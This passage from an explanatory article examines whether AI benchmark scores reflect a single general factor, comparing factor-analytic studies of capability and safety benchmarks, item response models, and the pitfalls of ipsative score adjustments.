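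An earlier round included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which have nearly equal index scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that both averaged 65%. This percentage is the share of requirements that a model's work met, out of those Epoch AI would apply to an employee. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, that round used only 11 tasks, so a few tasks could change a model's average considerably.

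A strong general factor makes similar scores likely for such a pair, but does not guarantee them. If a new test has a loading of 0.87 on the factor, the factor explains 75% of the test's variance. Two models with the same factor value will then typically differ on the test by √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.7 standard deviations. If the standard deviation among models were 20 points, the typical gap would be about 14 points.

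One pair of models cannot show how strongly the index and real work are related, because a correlation across two models is always +1 or −1, or undefined if the models tie. A tie on 11 tasks also doesn't show that two models are equally good at work in general, because their relative strengths may differ from field to field. For example, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields but found it weak at software engineering. Estimating how well the index predicts work among equally strong models would require testing many such pairs on the same large set of tasks.

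## What happens when unlike prompt sets are analysed together

Most score tables that yield a general factor cover only knowledge, reasoning and coding, which developers try to improve together. Adding benchmarks written for other purposes, such as safety, directly tests how general the factor is. When the same models answer both kinds of benchmark, one factor is no longer enough to explain the scores. Capability scores still vary together, but many safety scores vary separately from them and partly from each other.

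### Fifty-six benchmarks and one set of models

Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers meant it to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model, and four on which scores mostly reflected answer format.

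Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks correlated strongly with one another. Excluding summarisation, which was an outlier, two capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than two with different labels. Safety benchmarks correlated much less strongly with one another. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks. Correlations between capability and safety benchmarks were mostly weak or negative.

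Two benchmarks that correlate weakly have little in common, but a strong negative correlation means that they have a lot in common and are scored in opposite directions. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and because it is a safety benchmark, models score higher when they don't know the answers. With the scoring reversed, it is much like any other knowledge test. Such a benchmark breaks the positive manifold but can still have a large negative loading on the general factor.

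A benchmark's label can also be misleading. BBQ, a test of social bias, might describe two people and ask which of them is strong, when the text doesn't say. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

### One trait or two

In the question-by-question test described earlier, Desai and colleagues compared a single trait for both benchmarks with a separate trait for each. Either way, the chance that AI model m answers question i correctly is

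σ(θ_m − b_i)

where θ_m is the AI model's trait, b_i is the question's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how much better separate traits ranked hidden correct answers above hidden wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
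| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small partly because both versions estimate how hard each question is, which already helps a lot in predicting answers. The comparison between rows is more useful, since separate traits improve predictions less when a knowledge benchmark is paired with a reasoning benchmark than when two reasoning benchmarks are paired. There is therefore little sign that knowledge and reasoning are distinct traits in these models.

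The largest gain is for refusal and over-refusal. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model does well by answering them. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark correlate at −0.42 on average, but this doesn't prove that two traits are needed. In the single-trait version, a higher trait value raises the chance of success on every question, so it cannot represent a model that refuses almost everything and therefore does well on one kind of benchmark and badly on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scoring of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they don't describe doing so for over-refusal.

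A single trait of strictness seems to cover both refusal and over-refusal. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks using 134 models with complete results. They found three refusal benchmarks at one end of a factor and an over-refusal benchmark at the other.

Safety as a whole needed more than one factor. The truthfulness and strictness factors were almost uncorrelated (0.01), and a third factor covered harm that depends on context. A one-factor model accounted for 47% of the variance, which is within the usual range for human test batteries, but it fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, far above the 0.08 that Federiakin treats as acceptable. An analyst who looked only at the percentage of variance might have reported a general factor of safety.

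### Two dimensions from 34,000 questions

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies a related method to individual questions. It uses results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It estimates several abilities for each model and how much each question depends on them, without using the benchmarks' labels. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

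The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each of the two dimensions. Safer models have lower values on Ai2's safety dimension, so the last column reverses the signs.

| Benchmark | Intended purpose | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
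| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ and WMDP scores track general reasoning, in line with Desai and colleagues' results. XSTest is split between the two dimensions, and half of its questions test over-refusal.

On the six reasoning benchmarks alone, which make up the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Federiakin found that one factor explained 54 to 59% of the variance. The two studies used different models, but comparing them suggests that the number of dimensions depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set could produce different dimensions.

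A single benchmark can also contain unlike prompt sets. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts, which mainly reflect safety, and 250 harmless ones, which reflect general reasoning more than safety. The same is true of HarmBench's questions about copyrighted text, such as requests for song lyrics. A benchmark's average score combines these sets, and separating them requires the answers to individual questions.

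BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden answers, against 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. The gap is weak evidence for two dimensions, because the simpler method ignored how hard each question was. A one-dimensional version that also estimates difficulty would be a fairer comparison.

Estimating so much from 100 models is also difficult. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data these methods were designed for. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and estimated in each half how sharply each question separated strong models from weak ones. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the highest estimates in the first half of the models kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the second. Adding assumptions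 that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated its analysis, but that doesn't show that a different set of models would produce them.

### Purpose or format

Safety and capability benchmarks differ in format as well as purpose. Refusal benchmarks usually collect free responses that another model judges, while most capability benchmarks use multiple choice or check for an exact answer. Desai and colleagues found that they could predict the correlation between two benchmarks better from whether both used a model as judge than from whether they shared a label. A multiple-choice refusal test fell into the same group as other multiple-choice benchmarks, not the free-response refusal tests.

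BBQ and WMDP, the two safety benchmarks that correlate most closely with reasoning, are both multiple-choice tests. Part of the safety dimension may therefore reflect how models write free-text answers, or how judges grade them. But format cannot explain everything, since refusal and over-refusal benchmarks share a format and still correlate negatively with each other.

### What the separation rules out

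These results show that a collection of prompts does not always produce a single factor, even when the models differ in strength. Pooling groups of models creates a positive correlation between two benchmarks only if the same groups lead on both, and stronger models do not consistently refuse harmful requests more often. This difference can appear in the scores because the design is crossed, with every model answering both kinds of prompt.

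The separation does not show that a capability factor exists among equally strong models. Suppose half the models are strong and half weak, with a gap of three within-group standard deviations on every capability test. Suppose also that half of each group comes from cautious developers and half from permissive ones, with an equally large gap on every refusal test, and that no two scores correlate within any of the four resulting groups. Across all the models, capability tests would correlate with one another at 0.69, as would refusal tests, but capability tests would not correlate with refusal tests. An analysis would find two clear dimensions, although neither exists among models of equal strength and caution.

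Desai and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting their models at October 2024. In both halves, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly than those with different labels. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 in the older models to 0.38 in the newer ones. The pattern therefore does not depend on combining the two periods, but each half still contains both weak and strong models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for a dominant general ability, and suggest removing the first principal component in future work.

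### Subtracting each model's average

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with visual skills in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*. They gave 39 models that accept images 20 subtests from a set of psychological tests, covering ten skills such as visual memory and mental rotation. Subtests of the same skill correlated at 0.698 on average, and subtests of different skills at 0.487. After the researchers subtracted each model's average score from its 20 scores, these correlations fell to 0.232 and −0.06.

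Subtracting each model's overall strength forces the correlations below zero on average, so the −0.06 does not show that different visual skills have nothing in common once overall strength is removed. Each model's 20 adjusted scores must add up to zero, like the leftover scores in Krakauer's analysis. If p such scores have equal variances, their average correlation is −1/(p − 1), which is about −0.053 for 20 subtests.

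This result is the same however strongly the subtests correlated beforehand. Twenty subtests with equal variances have correlations of −0.053 after the subtraction, whether they all correlated at 0.487 before it or were completely unrelated. The figure of −0.06 therefore cannot be used to distinguish a strong general factor from none.

The average correlation between subtests of different skills is slightly less negative than we would expect. Only 14 of the 190 pairs of subtests measure the same skill. If these pairs average 0.232 and all the subtests have equal variances, the other 176 pairs must average about −0.075. The real variances differ, so an exact match is unlikely.

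Psychologists call scores adjusted in this way ipsative. Jackson and Alwin (1980), in *Factor Analysis of Ipsative Measures*, trace the term to Raymond Cattell's work in 1944 and note that such scores add up to the same constant for every person. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, warns that analysing them like ordinary scores gives misleading results. Some analysts make the adjustment deliberately. The documentation for *fa.random function*, a statistical tool, explains that subtracting each person's average in effect removes a general factor before the analysis. Failing to find a general factor afterwards is therefore no evidence that the original scores lacked one.

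Huang and colleagues use the adjusted figures to argue that subtests of the same skill belong together, and the results support that. The gap between same-skill and different-skill correlations was 0.21 before the subtraction and 0.29 after it, so the models have particular visual strengths and weaknesses beyond their overall level.

The original correlation of 0.487 does not clearly show a general factor either. The models' total scores ranged from 2.4% to 55.9%, so differences in overall strength could have produced much of the correlation. The reliability calculation also counts the average undergraduate, who scored 78.8%, as a fortieth test taker. If the correlations include that row too, it could have raised them. A single row three standard deviations above the mean of the other 39 on two unrelated subtests makes those subtests correlate at about 0.18.

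Removing the first principal component, as Desai and colleagues suggest, has a similar effect to subtracting the average when the component weights all benchmarks about equally. With 48 benchmarks, the forced average correlation is only about −0.02, so the distortion would be much smaller than in Krakauer's table of five.

### Why studies disagree on the number of factors

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the study interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word in a text) and reasoning. The three-factor model's fit was poor (RMSEA = 0.26), which Burnell and colleagues attribute to the small number of language models.

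The three factors are compatible with a general factor because they were correlated. If they are treated as three tests, Spearman's product rule gives loadings on a general factor of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The general factor would then be almost identical to comprehension. One study may therefore report three correlated factors where another reports a general factor and several narrower ones, as in a bifactor model.

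Burnell and colleagues also report how each factor correlates with model size and with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions). Readers can use these figures to estimate how strongly the factors would correlate with each other if either model size or instruction tuning were held constant.

| Pair of factors | Correlation | With size held constant | With tuning held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
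| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.57 |

These estimates are very rough because they come from only 29 models. Larger models did better on all three factors, so pooling models of different sizes strengthened the correlations between the factors. The eight instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text, so including them weakened the correlation between those two factors. Mixing models can therefore add factors as well as strengthen a general one.

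The ADeLe Team, which has developed a different method of evaluation, argues that such disagreements should be expected. Factor analysis finds only abilities on which the models in the table differ. An ability that every model has, or that none has, produces no factor, so the structure can change with each generation of models. The tests must also be varied enough. For example, Burnell and colleagues included several tests of next-word prediction, while Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests included none, so a language-modelling factor could hardly have appeared in their results. The ADeLe Team also cites the two components that Epoch AI found using mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

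Analyses of the same leaderboard can find different structures. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* analysed more than 1,500 models on six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks and controlled for the base model. It reports three abilities linked in sequence: general problem-solving, then instruction following, then mathematics.

The ADeLe Team goes further and argues that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities while also calling their abilities uneven. That argument is less convincing, because the number of factors describes how models differ from one another, not how many abilities each one has. Even if one factor explains 75% of the variance, much of the remaining 25% can reflect individual models' strengths and weaknesses.

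### Rating what each question demands

The ADeLe team instead defines the abilities in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses many of the same scales, GPT-4o follows detailed rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5. The ADeLe team then plots how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. The level at which its success rate drops indicates how much of that ability it has.

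This avoids the problem of pooling test takers, because a profile needs only one model's answers. Adding a hundred weak models to the study would not change that profile. The profiles are also useful for prediction. The ADeLe Team reports that, for 15 models on unfamiliar types of task, statistical models based on the ratings scored a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one between 73% and 85% of the time.

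The method relies instead on the scales and ratings being sound. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every list of abilities reflects the culture that produced it. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of list matters little if the statistical models built on it are good, so accurate predictions do not show that these 18 abilities are the right ones either.

Questions can also mix abilities. If the questions that demand the most reasoning also demand the most specialist knowledge, a model may fail them for lack of knowledge and appear to reason badly. The ADeLe Team tries to control for this when it estimates each ability, but it needs enough questions that demand a lot of one ability and little of the others.

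Separate profiles also do not show whether a general factor exists. A model's 18 abilities could be at very different levels and still all tend to be higher in stronger models. To find out, researchers would have to correlate the abilities across many models, and the answer would again depend on which models they chose.
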